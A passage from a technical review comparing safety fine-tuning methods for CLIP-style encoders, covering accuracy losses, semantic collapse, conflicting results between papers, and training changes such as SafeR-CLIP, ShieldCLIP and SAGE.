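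The split between 7.0 and 15.1 points comes from one training run of each encoder, at one balance between the losses, so it describes Safe-CLIP's redirection, not redirection in general. Accuracy also fell when the team applied Safe-CLIP's method to SigLIP, a pair of encoders similar to CLIP's but trained with a different loss. The average on the eleven datasets dropped from 83.8% to 71.3%.

### Correct captions treated as wrong answers

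Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the contrastive redirection loss, $R_{\mathrm{con}}$. For each unsafe image, the only correct match under this loss is the safe caption paired with it in ViSU. Every other caption in the batch counts as wrong, so any that would describe a safe version of the scene equally well is a false negative.

Suppose, for example, that a batch has three safe captions, and an unsafe image has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its assigned caption, 0.6 with another valid caption and 0.1 with an unrelated one. At a temperature of $\tau=0.1$, InfoNCE gives the three captions weights of $e^5\approx148.4$, $e^6\approx403.4$ and $e^1\approx2.7$. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.268, 0.727 and 0.005, and a loss of $-\log 0.268\approx1.32$.

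The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity $s_j$ gives the strength of the push on it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j-y_j}{\tau},$$

where $p_j$ is the caption's probability and $y_j$ is 1 for the assigned caption and 0 for the others. The values are about $-7.3$, $+7.3$ and $+0.05$. Training raises the first similarity and lowers the other two, and more than 99% of the downward push falls on the valid caption. A larger batch dilutes this only somewhat. With 46 unrelated captions instead of one, which makes a batch of 48, the valid caption still takes 76% of the push.

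InfoNCE always pushes hardest on the closest answer marked as wrong. This helps when the answer really is wrong, and CLIP's original training depends on it. It does harm when the assigned caption is a poor match and the same batch contains a better one. In one ViSU example, the unsafe caption describes a deadly-looking gun on a table next to a child, and its assigned safe caption describes a cake on a table next to fruit. A caption about a child sitting at a table with food would be closer, but the loss would push the image away from it. Another unsafe caption, about a man robbing a cash register, is paired with a safe caption about a snowboarder.

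Pairs this bad are probably a minority, since the people who checked ViSU judged 82.8% of its caption pairs to match in meaning. But a good pair can have false negatives too, because COCO contains many similar scenes.

In one experiment, replacing this loss with one that does not use the other captions in the batch raised average accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%, recovering 4.2 of the 15.1 points lost to redirection. The new loss also pushes unsafe inputs away from their old embeddings, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives, but it suggests that they account for well under half of the drop in accuracy.

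### What generated pictures lose

Zero-shot classification uses both encoders, while Stable Diffusion uses only the text encoder. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested how several safety methods affect the images Stable Diffusion generates from harmless prompts. Besides TIFA, they used GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three giraffes", that tests whether the right objects appear in the right number and colour. They averaged the scores on four of its tasks and left out two on which the unmodified model already scored very low.

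The comparison includes RECE, STEREO and MACE, three concept-erasure methods that change the generator. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the other scores.

| Method | Part changed | TIFA | GenEval | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 | none | 76.3 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| DES | text encoder | 71.6 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 63.1 | 54.2 | 23.9 | 20.7 |
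| SafeR-CLIP | text encoder | 60.7 | 39.5 | 22.4 | 32.3 |
| Safe-CLIP | text encoder | 60.1 | 39.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 |
| RECE | generator | 74.8 | 56.2 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| Safety guidance (medium) | sampling | 73.9 | 58.4 | 25.5 | 21.9 |
| STEREO | generator | 69.9 | 46.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| MACE | generator | 62.6 | 36.2 | 23.8 | 24.9 |

Most of the damage from DES doesn't show up in FID or CLIPScore, but Safe-CLIP does badly on every measure. On GenEval, the unmodified model drew a single requested object 98.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% with Safe-CLIP. For two objects, the rate fell from 34.9% to 9.2%. Safe-CLIP's TIFA score of 60.1 is also worse than it looks, because two thirds of TIFA's questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing at those alone would score about 33 points.

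DES lowered the score by 13 points on food questions but by only about one point on spatial relations. The drop seems to be larger for longer prompts. On 100 harmless prompts from the DPG-Bench benchmark, averaging 66 words, DES lowered the score from 56.1 to 44.5. That is a relative drop of 21%, compared with 6% on TIFA, though the sample is small and a different model, GPT-4o, judged the results.

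Changing the encoder doesn't always hurt performance on ordinary tasks more than changing the generator does. DES keeps more detail than STEREO or MACE, and it scores slightly above RECE on GenEval. But medium safety guidance, which changes no weights, scores higher than every retrained encoder in the table on both TIFA and GenEval.

### Semantic collapse

To explain these losses, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues looked at how safety training moves the embeddings of harmless prompts. They found that the embeddings bunch together and that their neighbours change, and they call this combination semantic collapse. In the original encoder, for instance, "three golden retrievers" should be close to "three dogs" and much further from "cat". If safety training moves "cat" close to "three golden retrievers", the generator may have trouble telling the two prompts apart.

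They measure the bunching with the spread of $B$ prompt embeddings $z^{(i)}$, each scaled to length one, around their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\bigl\lVert z^{(i)}-\bar z\bigr\rVert^2,\qquad R_s=\frac{S_\theta}{S_0}.$$

Here $S_\theta$ is the spread after safety training and $S_0$ is the spread before it. A spread ratio $R_s$ below 1 means the embeddings have moved closer together.

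For the change of neighbours, they list the $K$ nearest prompts to prompt $i$ before training, $\mathcal N_i^{(0)}$, and after it, $\mathcal N_i^{(\theta)}$. The overlap is the number of prompts on both lists divided by the number on either:

$$J_i=\frac{\lvert\mathcal N_i^{(0)}\cap\mathcal N_i^{(\theta)}\rvert}{\lvert\mathcal N_i^{(0)}\cup\mathcal N_i^{(\theta)}\rvert}.$$

Suppose two harmless prompts have embeddings 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and their spread is 0.25. Safety training then rotates each embedding about 3.4 degrees towards the other. Each new embedding still has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with its old one, so a preservation loss that compares prompts one at a time stays near zero. But the cosine similarity between the two prompts has risen to 0.6 and their spread has fallen to 0.20, a spread ratio of 0.80. With $K=5$, if one of a prompt's five neighbours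 changes, the old and new neighbour lists share four prompts out of six distinct ones, so the overlap is 0.67. If two change, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

DES has a spread ratio of 0.80 and an average overlap of 0.52 on the TIFA prompts. AdvUnlearn, which loses far more on TIFA, has a lower spread ratio of about 0.71 but almost the same overlap, 0.50. So the overlap does little to explain why AdvUnlearn loses so much more.

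The stronger evidence comes from comparing categories of TIFA questions for DES alone. Categories whose prompts bunched together more, or changed neighbours more, lost more detail. The size of the TIFA loss has a correlation of $-0.86$ with the spread ratio and $-0.90$ with the neighbour overlap. Food has a spread ratio of only 0.68 and the largest loss.

However, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues report TIFA scores for only eleven categories. If all eleven went into the calculation, the usual 95% intervals run from about $-0.54$ to $-0.96$ for the first correlation and from $-0.65$ to $-0.97$ for the second. These intervals are too narrow, because they assume eleven independent observations. One prompt can have questions in several categories, so the categories share prompts and pictures. Food alone could also account for much of the result, since it lost 13.0 points and the next largest loss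 was 9.1, for materials.

The correlations make chance an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but they can't show that the bunching causes the errors. The DES encoder was trained on sexual prompts, and some categories may use words whose embeddings lie closer to those prompts. Training might then disturb these categories more in several ways, of which bunching is only one. A better test is to prevent the bunching and see whether the details return. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues did this with their method, SAGE, which recovers most of the TIFA loss.

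Semantic collapse also can't be the only cause of lost detail. MACE modifies the generator but not the text encoder, so the prompt embeddings don't change, yet its TIFA score is 62.6.

### Why papers disagree about Safe-CLIP

Poppi and colleagues, who made Safe-CLIP, report much less damage. Their ShieldCLIP paper gives Safe-CLIP an FID of 15.7 with Stable Diffusion v1.4, only one point worse than the unmodified model, while Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues give it 33.4. Sample size explains only part of the gap. FID tends to come out higher with fewer pictures, and Poppi's team generated 30,000 while Yousaf's generated 10,000, but the unmodified model's FID differs by only 2.5 points between the two papers.

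Comparing the results for three encoders suggests another explanation. The table shows Poppi and colleagues' similarity scores multiplied by 100 to match CLIPScore's scale.

| Measure, with Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Source | Original CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Poppi and colleagues | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.7 |
| FID | Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues | 17.2 | 32.3 | 33.4 |
| CLIPScore | Poppi and colleagues | 26.6 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
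| CLIPScore | Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues | 26.5 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Harmful rate on I2P (%) | Poppi and colleagues | 38.1 | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| Harmful rate on I2P (%) | Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues | 37.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

The papers report nearly the same CLIPScore and harmful rate for the original CLIP and for SafeR-CLIP, but different values for Safe-CLIP. A difference in protocol should have affected the results for all three encoders, so the teams were probably testing different versions of Safe-CLIP.

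Their descriptions of their methods fit this. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP for nine passes through the data. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues say they used public checkpoints for earlier methods, but also that they followed the SafeR-CLIP paper's set-up for Safe-CLIP. Poppi and colleagues don't identify their checkpoint. They most likely used the original encoder, because when they used real unsafe photographs as queries, their rates of unsafe first results exactly matched those in the original Safe-CLIP paper.

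The retrained copy also redirects unsafe captions more strongly. Given an unsafe caption from ViSU, it ranked the matching safe image first 14.5% of the time, compared with 8.0% for the original. So the copy seems safer but less useful. Neither team compared the two encoders directly, and the reason for the difference is unknown, though a different number of training passes could produce it.

Two other results from Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues suggest the same. They list a CLIPScore of 25.7 for Safe-CLIP with Stable Diffusion v1.5, compared with 22.3 with v1.4, although both versions use the same text encoder. The nudity counts listed beside it for DES and the unmodified model match those that Ahn and Jung published, so the 25.7 may come from Ahn and Jung's tests of another copy of Safe-CLIP. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of detailed prompts, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues list no result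 for Safe-CLIP, but they list one for "VISU", the name of its training data. That entry scores 0.39 for colour, against 0.37 for the unmodified model and 0.22 for SafeR-CLIP. They don't explain the label, but if it refers to the original Safe-CLIP, that encoder loses little on the benchmark.

The disagreement over zero-shot accuracy has a different main cause. Poppi and colleagues tested six datasets:

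| Dataset | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 87.6 | −6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7 | 61.1 | +0.4 |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 63.6 | 54.2 | −9.4 |
| Food-101 | 88.1 | 74.8 | −13.3 |
| Caltech-101 | 74.8 | 64.4 | −10.4 |
| Imagenette | 99.7 | 98.5 | −1.2 |
| Average | 80.2 | 73.4 | −6.8 |

The average loss on these six datasets is about 7 points, compared with 22 on the eleven in the SafeR-CLIP paper. Only Caltech-101 is in both sets. Two of the six, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, have just ten classes, so an encoder can lose a lot of detail and still classify images correctly. The eleven include pet breeds, car models and flower species, which have to be told apart by small differences.

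SafeR-CLIP loses 14.1 points on the eleven datasets and 3.2 on the six. This difference gives an idea of how much the choice of datasets matters, since the two teams' other results for this encoder mostly agree. For Safe-CLIP, the teams used different copies of the encoder, which probably adds to the gap, but neither team tested both copies on the same datasets. The split into 7.0 and 15.1 points therefore applies to the retrained copy, and the original encoder may lose less.

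Both teams found the largest loss on food, one on Food-101 out of six datasets and the other on TIFA, where Safe-CLIP's food score falls from 84.1 to 58.1. This may be a coincidence, since one test uses photographs and the other generated pictures, and the encoders probably differ.

### Describing photographs and answering questions about them

LLaVA seems to lose less than the zero-shot results would suggest. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues swapped its image encoder and had it describe harmless NoCaps photographs of objects that COCO lacks. They compared the descriptions with human captions mainly using BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, and SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned. Replacing the original encoder with Safe-CLIP lowered the BLEU-4 score from 15.9 to 13.9 and the SPICE score from 15.3 to 14.5. These are relative losses of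 13% and 5%, compared with the 30% the same team measured for zero-shot accuracy. The safe-only encoder accounted for almost half of the BLEU-4 loss and none of the SPICE loss.

The loss may be smaller for several reasons. A caption can be correct with just "a dog", whereas a classification test requires the breed. LLaVA also uses the grid of image features rather than the single embedding that Safe-CLIP's training losses act on, and its language model can fill in likely details.

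Answering questions is a harder test, because a question can be about something that a caption would leave out. The team ran this test on a newer assistant, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, after replacing its SigLIP image encoder with a version trained by the SafeR-CLIP method. The three benchmarks were MMBench, which has multiple-choice questions about pictures; MMMU, which has university-level questions about diagrams and images; and POPE, which has questions about whether a given object is present.

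| Benchmark | Original encoder | SafeR-CLIP version |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| MMMU | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| POPE | 89.1 | 87.7 |

The average loss is about 2.4 points, although the same encoder loses 7.2 points in zero-shot accuracy. Retraining also cut the share of unsafe output on NudeNet's images from 19.6% to 9.4%. The team didn't run these benchmarks with Safe-CLIP, but Safe-CLIP's version of SigLIP loses 12.5 points in zero-shot accuracy, so it would probably do worse on them too.

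None of the three benchmarks focuses on harmless pictures that resemble unsafe ones, such as medical photographs or paintings of nudes. Redirection is most likely to change the model's answers on these pictures, so a hospital or museum could have a serious problem that the average doesn't show.

### Broken pictures that count as safe

Damage to an encoder can also make it look safer than it is, because a classifier for nudity or violence will detect neither in an image with nothing recognisable in it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifiers NudeNet and Q16 often label the meaningless noise from a broken generator as safe.

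In an extreme case from the ShieldCLIP experiments, Poppi and colleagues trained a version of their encoder with only cosine losses, leaving out InfoNCE. On unsafe prompts from their own dataset, it reduced Stable Diffusion's harmful rate from 25.4% to 2.8%, so by that measure alone it was better than Safe-CLIP, at 6.1%. But on ordinary COCO captions, FID rose from 14.7 with the unmodified model to 80.3, CLIPScore fell from 26.6 to 9.6, and the pictures had almost nothing to do with the prompts.

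A test that sorts pictures into more than two classes can catch such failures. *ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to class pictures as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe or not relevant to the prompt. On prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a set designed to draw nudity out of protected models, RECE produced no fully unsafe pictures and only 2.5% partly unsafe ones, but 45.6% were not relevant, compared with 3.8% for the unmodified model. On two other sets of prompts, only 8.5% and 4.2% of RECE's pictures were irrelevant, so the failure depends heavily on the prompt.

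Kil, Park and colleagues tested only methods that act on the generator or its sampling, so the corresponding share for retrained encoders is unknown. It could be substantial for the copy of Safe-CLIP that Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues tested. When asked for a single ordinary object, Stable Diffusion with that encoder failed to draw it in almost a quarter of attempts. If it fails as often on unsafe prompts, part of the fall in its harmful rate comes from a general failure to draw what users ask for.

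## Training changes that recover lost accuracy

Redirection caused about two thirds of the drop in zero-shot accuracy that Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues measured for Safe-CLIP. Most attempts to recover the lost accuracy therefore change how training treats unsafe examples. SafeR-CLIP moves them a shorter distance, and ShieldCLIP leaves alone the ones that turn out to be harmless. SAGE keeps the redirection of DES and adds losses that stop harmless prompts from bunching together. Unsafe Weights Manipulation and HySAC depart further from Safe-CLIP. Unsafe Weights Manipulation edits some of the encoder's weights without any training, and HySAC uses a curved embedding space.

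### SafeR-CLIP: nearer targets

SafeR-CLIP keeps Safe-CLIP's preservation losses and makes three changes to redirection. The first replaces the contrastive loss $R_{\mathrm{con}}$, which treats valid safe captions as wrong answers when they share a batch. For an unsafe image $v^\star$ with unsafe caption $t^\star$ and safe caption $t$, the new loss is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl[\cos(\mathcal V(v^\star),\mathcal T_0(t^\star))-\cos(\mathcal V(v^\star),\mathcal T_0(t))\bigr]\Bigr),$$

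averaged over the batch, with a mirrored version for unsafe captions. The only wrong answer is now the image's own unsafe caption, so the loss pushes no safe caption away.

Suppose the image has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its unsafe caption and 0.2 with its safe one. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{0.1})\approx0.74$. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to 0.64, but the magnitude of its gradient with respect to their difference only falls from 0.52 to 0.48. With a small temperature, InfoNCE has almost no gradient once the correct match has a clearly higher similarity than the alternatives. This loss has no temperature and its gradient stays large, so the other losses have to determine where the embedding settles.

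The second change is the target itself. Before training, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues compare each unsafe caption with every safe caption in ViSU, using the original text encoder, and pick the closest:

$$\hat t_i=\arg\max_{t_j}\cos\bigl(\mathcal T_0(t_i^\star),\mathcal T_0(t_j)\bigr).$$

This caption and its photograph replace the assigned safe pair in all the redirection losses. A shorter move should need smaller changes to the weights, and SafeR-CLIP's weights did stay closer to the original model's than Safe-CLIP's did. Averaging the three closest captions instead reduced how often the model retrieved the safe caption for an unsafe image from 24.6% to 19.4%, with almost the same zero-shot accuracy.

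The third change is the order of the examples. The team sorts the pairs by how similar their captions are. The first pass through the data uses only the easy pairs, those with the most similar captions. The second adds the medium pairs, and the remaining seven use all the pairs.

The table shows the effect of adding these changes one at a time. The last two columns give the percentage of unsafe ViSU queries that returned their own safe partner first.

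| Training | Zero-shot accuracy, eleven datasets | Unsafe caption finds safe image | Unsafe image finds safe caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2 | 14.5 | 23.8 |
| + new contrastive loss | 56.4 | 28.0 | 22.1 |
| + nearest safe target | 58.6 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| + easy pairs first | 60.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 |

The new loss improved accuracy and nearly doubled the score for unsafe captions, so part of Safe-CLIP's accuracy loss did not make it safer. Together, the three changes recover 8.0 of the 15.1 points lost to redirection. The team used a single random seed throughout, so the smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

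### A benchmark with closer pairs

ViSU's mismatched pairs also make it a poor test, because the "correct" safe image may have little to do with the query, and an encoder can fail to find it for that reason. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues therefore built NSFWCaps, a set of 1,000 quadruplets based on NoCaps. The language model Llama 3 70B added something harmful to each caption while keeping the rest of the scene. For example, it added a handgun next to the vase in "A vase filled with white flowers sits on top of a table". An image generator then drew the unsafe scenes. The team kept only images that NudeNet and Q16 flagged, then selected the pairs with the most similar captions. The average similarity between safe and unsafe captions, measured with a separate encoder, is 0.81, compared with 0.62 in ViSU.

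On NSFWCaps, SafeR-CLIP retrieved the corresponding safe image for an unsafe caption 79.5% of the time, compared with 35.4% for Safe-CLIP and 3.8% for the original CLIP. For retrieving safe captions from unsafe images, the scores were 72.3%, 47.1% and 7.9%. However, the benchmark suits SafeR-CLIP because it contains only pairs with very similar captions, and SafeR-CLIP trains on exactly such pairs.

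The 79.5% is also far above the target condition's limit, which is about half of the 81.8% that SafeR-CLIP gets with harmless captions. SafeR-CLIP must therefore place many unsafe images elsewhere, where unsafe captions no longer retrieve them.

### Where SafeR-CLIP's gains disappear

The recovered accuracy barely carries over to image generation. In tests by Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, SafeR-CLIP scored 60.7 on TIFA and Safe-CLIP 60.1, while the unmodified model scored 76.3. One possible reason is that most of the gain came from the image encoder, which Stable Diffusion doesn't use. Another is that SafeR-CLIP's losses act directly only on the embedding of the whole caption, not on the token vectors that Stable Diffusion uses. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

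There is also a conflict over safety. Two teams used real unsafe photographs to search for captions and counted how often the first result was unsafe:

| Tested by | Encoder | NudeNet | NSFW URLs | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues | Original CLIP | 94.1 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 13.0 | 21.1 | 14.2 |
| | SafeR-CLIP | 10.7 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Poppi and colleagues | Original CLIP | 65.6 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
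| | Safe-CLIP | 28.8 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| | SafeR-CLIP | 70.3 | 53.0 | 52.7 |

In the later tests, which Poppi and colleagues ran for the ShieldCLIP paper, SafeR-CLIP is less safe than the original CLIP on two of the three sources. The two set-ups clearly differ, since the original CLIP's scores change too. A harder pool of captions would tend to raise every encoder's rate, but it doesn't explain why SafeR-CLIP's rate goes from far below the original's to above it.

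In the opposite direction, using unsafe captions to search for images, Poppi and colleagues found that SafeR-CLIP never ranked an unsafe image first. This fits the idea that it moves unsafe images to where caption searches don't find them. But when such an image is the query, the search still has to return the nearest caption, which may well be unsafe. Both teams found that the image encoder makes LLaVA's descriptions of unsafe photographs much safer, so the encoder isn't simply broken. On NudeNet images, the share of unsafe descriptions fell from 75.5% to 25.4% in one paper and from 58.6% to 17.4% in the other. The results for search by image remain in doubt, and settling them would require running both protocols on the same copy of SafeR-CLIP.

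### SafeR-CLIP with safety guidance

Safety guidance works with any text encoder, and Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues combined it with SafeR-CLIP in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They also tried negative prompting, a simpler technique that steers each step away from a list of unwanted content. The table gives the rates of harmful images on I2P.

| Sampling | Original encoder | SafeR-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.1 | 16.0 |
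| Weak guidance | 23.7 | 13.9 |
| Medium guidance | 17.4 | 12.8 |
| Strong guidance | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Negative prompting | 12.3 | 11.9 |

SafeR-CLIP helps a lot with weak guidance, but hardly changes the average rate with strong guidance. There, adding it reduced the rate for sexual prompts from 4.2% to 1.7% and for violent ones from 18.6% to 15.6%, but raised it from 8.4% to 10.8% for illegal activity and from 11.2% to 13.0% for self-harm.

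For someone who only runs Stable Diffusion, strong guidance alone looks like the better choice. It is safer than SafeR-CLIP alone, and in the ShieldCLIP experiments it also had a better FID (19.2 against 25.4) and CLIPScore (23.9 against 22.8).

### ShieldCLIP: redirecting only what is unsafe

Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP both treat every generated caption and image in ViSU as unsafe. But a language model asked for a harmful caption sometimes writes a harmless one, and a harmful caption can produce a harmless picture. For example, a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office, and training then moves that picture's embedding unnecessarily.

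Poppi and colleagues made ViSUv2, a dataset that labels each generated caption and image separately. Its 195,000 quadruplets are built from the photographs and captions in COCO and Flickr30k. For each safe caption, the team found the 50 most similar of 578 harmful concepts and picked one at random. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the caption around that concept, and one of two image generators made an image from the new caption. Llama also labelled the captions, while NudeNet and Q16 labelled the images. An image counted as unsafe if either one flagged it.

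| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | unsafe | 52.3% |
| unsafe | safe | 30.5% |
| safe | unsafe | 8.4% |
| safe | safe | 8.8% |

In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one part is safe. The problem is mostly with the images, of which 39.3% are safe, compared with 17.2% of the captions. The labels contain errors too. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, they matched the majority judgment of human raters for 86% of captions and 81% of images.

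ShieldCLIP's training losses depend on these labels. Let $(v,t)$ be a real, safe image and its caption, and let $(\bar v,\bar t)$ be the generated pair. $C(a,b)$ is the negative of the average cosine similarity between matching embeddings, and $L$ is the InfoNCE loss. ShieldCLIP applies Safe-CLIP's two preservation losses to real pairs, so $\mathcal L_{\text{real}}=P_{\cos}+P_{\mathrm{con}}$.

A second preservation loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}$, has the same cosine and InfoNCE terms for generated content. Each cosine term applies only if that image or caption is safe, and the InfoNCE terms apply only if both are. The other three losses deal with unsafe content:

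$$\mathcal L_{\text{redir}}=\underbrace{C(\mathcal V(\bar v),\mathcal V_0(v))}_{\bar v\text{ unsafe}}+\underbrace{C(\mathcal T(\bar t),\mathcal T_0(t))}_{\bar t\text{ unsafe}}$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=\underbrace{L(\mathcal V(\bar v),\mathcal T_0(\bar t))}_{\text{only }\bar v\text{ unsafe}}+\underbrace{L(\mathcal V_0(\bar v),\mathcal T(\bar t))}_{\text{only }\bar t\text{ unsafe}}$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}=\underbrace{L(\mathcal T(\bar t),\mathcal V(\bar v))}_{\text{both unsafe}}$$

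In the fraud example, $\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}$ keeps the office picture where it was. $\mathcal L_{\text{redir}}$ pulls the caption towards the original safe caption, and $\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}$ matches it with the office picture. When both parts are unsafe, $\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}$ keeps them matched with each other as they move. Training minimises

$$0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{safe}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{redir}}+0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}+0.25\,\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}.$$

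The new data and the new losses each improve safety. With Stable Diffusion v1.4 on I2P, Safe-CLIP's harmful rate was 21.8%. Training with ShieldCLIP's losses on the old ViSU images and captions, newly labelled, reduced it to 7.4%. Training with Safe-CLIP's losses on ViSUv2 reduced it to 8.1%, and using both changes reduced it to 3.5%. The separate labels also contribute, since the rate was 6.7% when Poppi and colleagues trained ShieldCLIP with every generated item marked unsafe. Redirecting fewer examples made the encoder safer, perhaps because the extra ones had provided contradictory training signals.

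The full method also recovers accuracy. The table averages zero-shot accuracy over the six datasets that the team used for Safe-CLIP.

| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | Harmful rate on I2P | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 80.2 | 38.1 | 14.7 | 26.6 |
| Safe-CLIP | 73.4 | 21.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| SafeR-CLIP | 77.0 | 16.8 | 25.4 | 22.8 |
| ShieldCLIP | 78.5 | 3.5 | 17.8 | 25.5 |

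ShieldCLIP loses 1.7 points of accuracy on average, with the largest drop again on food, from 88.1% to 79.5%. These datasets are the easier of the two sets researchers have used, and ShieldCLIP has no published results on the flowers, cars and pets datasets where Safe-CLIP did worst, or on TIFA. Its generated pictures are slightly worse than Safe-CLIP's by both FID and CLIPScore. The experiments that separate the effect of the training data from that of the loss functions report only safety results, so they don't show which one restored the accuracy.

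### Rechecking ShieldCLIP with another classifier

ShieldCLIP was trained to redirect images selected by NudeNet and Q16, and the same two classifiers scored the pictures it produced. The encoder might therefore have learned to avoid only what they detect. If both classifiers miss a kind of harm, images showing it would be labelled safe in training and counted as safe again in the test.

Poppi and colleagues therefore scored the pictures again with LlavaGuard, which they hadn't used to label the data. On I2P, the harmful rate with Stable Diffusion v1.4 was 11.5% for Safe-CLIP, 8.7% for SafeR-CLIP, 2.1% for DES and 1.8% for ShieldCLIP. The original classifiers gave the same order, so ShieldCLIP's advantage over Safe-CLIP doesn't depend on them. Its lead over DES is too small to mean much. On Stable Diffusion XL, the lead is larger (1.8% against 7.0%), but the only DES version available for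 that model's second text encoder covers just sexual content.

Twenty human judges agreed with the classifiers when they compared pairs of pictures made from ViSUv2 prompts without knowing which method had made each one. With ties split evenly, they preferred ShieldCLIP to Safe-CLIP 88% of the time for safety and 76% of the time for keeping the prompt's harmless content. The human evaluation did not include DES, the closest competitor.

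The recheck covers only images. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B judged the safety of LLaVA's descriptions, and Llama had also labelled ViSUv2's captions. ShieldCLIP's gains on these descriptions are small anyway. On NudeNet images, 12.5% of descriptions were unsafe with ShieldCLIP and 14.6% with Safe-CLIP, while Safe-CLIP did slightly better on SMID.

### Trading picture quality for safety

The clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost to extra safety comes from varying the weights of ShieldCLIP's losses. Poppi and colleagues trained five versions on the same data, ranging from one that favours preservation to one that favours redirection. The first two columns of results give the percentage of unsafe ViSUv2 queries for which the top result was unsafe. The third gives the rate of harmful pictures generated from ViSUv2 prompts, and the last two use ordinary COCO captions.

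| Version | Caption finds image | Image finds caption | Generated pictures | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High preservation | 18.9 | 34.5 | 3.3 | 15.1 | 25.8 |
| Medium preservation | 11.4 | 33.9 | 2.4 | 15.5 | 25.5 |
| Selected | 3.5 | 20.8 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| Medium redirection | 2.1 | 10.9 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 24.4 |
| High redirection | 1.5 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 24.1 |

Across the five versions, harmful retrieval of images falls from 18.9% to 1.5%, while FID rises from 15.1 to 19.6. Going from high preservation to the selected version accounts for most of the reduction, removing 15.4 points of harmful retrieval and adding 2.7 to FID. Going on to high redirection removes only 2.0 more points and adds another 1.8 to FID. This last step is a poor trade-off for generating pictures, where the harmful rate falls only from 1.0% to 0.7%, but it may be worthwhile for search by image,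 where the rate falls from 20.8% to 8.2%.

The damage is probably greater than these figures show. FID and CLIPScore didn't capture most of the damage that TIFA measured with DES, and the team didn't run TIFA on any of the five versions. The weight on $\mathcal L_{\text{coh}}$ also changes between versions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the balance between preservation and redirection.

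A sixth version, the cosine-only encoder that ruined Stable Diffusion's pictures, shows that the form of the losses matters as well as their weights. In retrieval, unsafe captions never returned an unsafe image, but unsafe images returned an unsafe caption 100% of the time. The encoder would therefore have looked perfectly safe if only caption searches had been tested. Without InfoNCE to push mismatched images and captions apart, the link between images and text broke down.

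### SAGE: keeping harmless prompts apart

SAGE counters semantic collapse, in which the embeddings of harmless prompts bunch together and get reshuffled. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues built it on DES, whose preservation loss compares each harmless prompt only with its own original embedding. SAGE keeps DES's losses and training prompts and adds two losses that compare harmless prompts with one another.

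The first acts on the spread of a batch, $S_\theta$, if it falls below its original value, $S_0$:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=\max(0,\;S_0-S_\theta).$$

In the earlier example of two prompts whose spread fell from 0.25 to 0.20, this loss would be 0.05, so training would push the prompts apart again.

The second loss concerns neighbours. For each harmless prompt, it takes the 15 prompts that were closest in the original encoder and compares their cosine similarities before and after training, $s_0(i,j)$ and $s_\theta(i,j)$. With both sets of values rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and with $\mathcal K$ the set of neighbouring pairs, the loss is

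$$L_{\text{local}}=1-\frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal K}s_\theta(i,j)\,s_0(i,j),$$

which is one minus the correlation between old and new similarities. Restoring the old similarities could also restore old associations with nudity. The team therefore adds the embedding of the word "nudity" to each new embedding before comparing them, and without this step more evasive prompts got through.

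| Method | TIFA | TIFA, food questions | GenEval | CLIPScore | Nudity on I2P's sexual prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 26.5 | 34.3 |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 1.2 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 59.8 | 26.4 | 1.2 |

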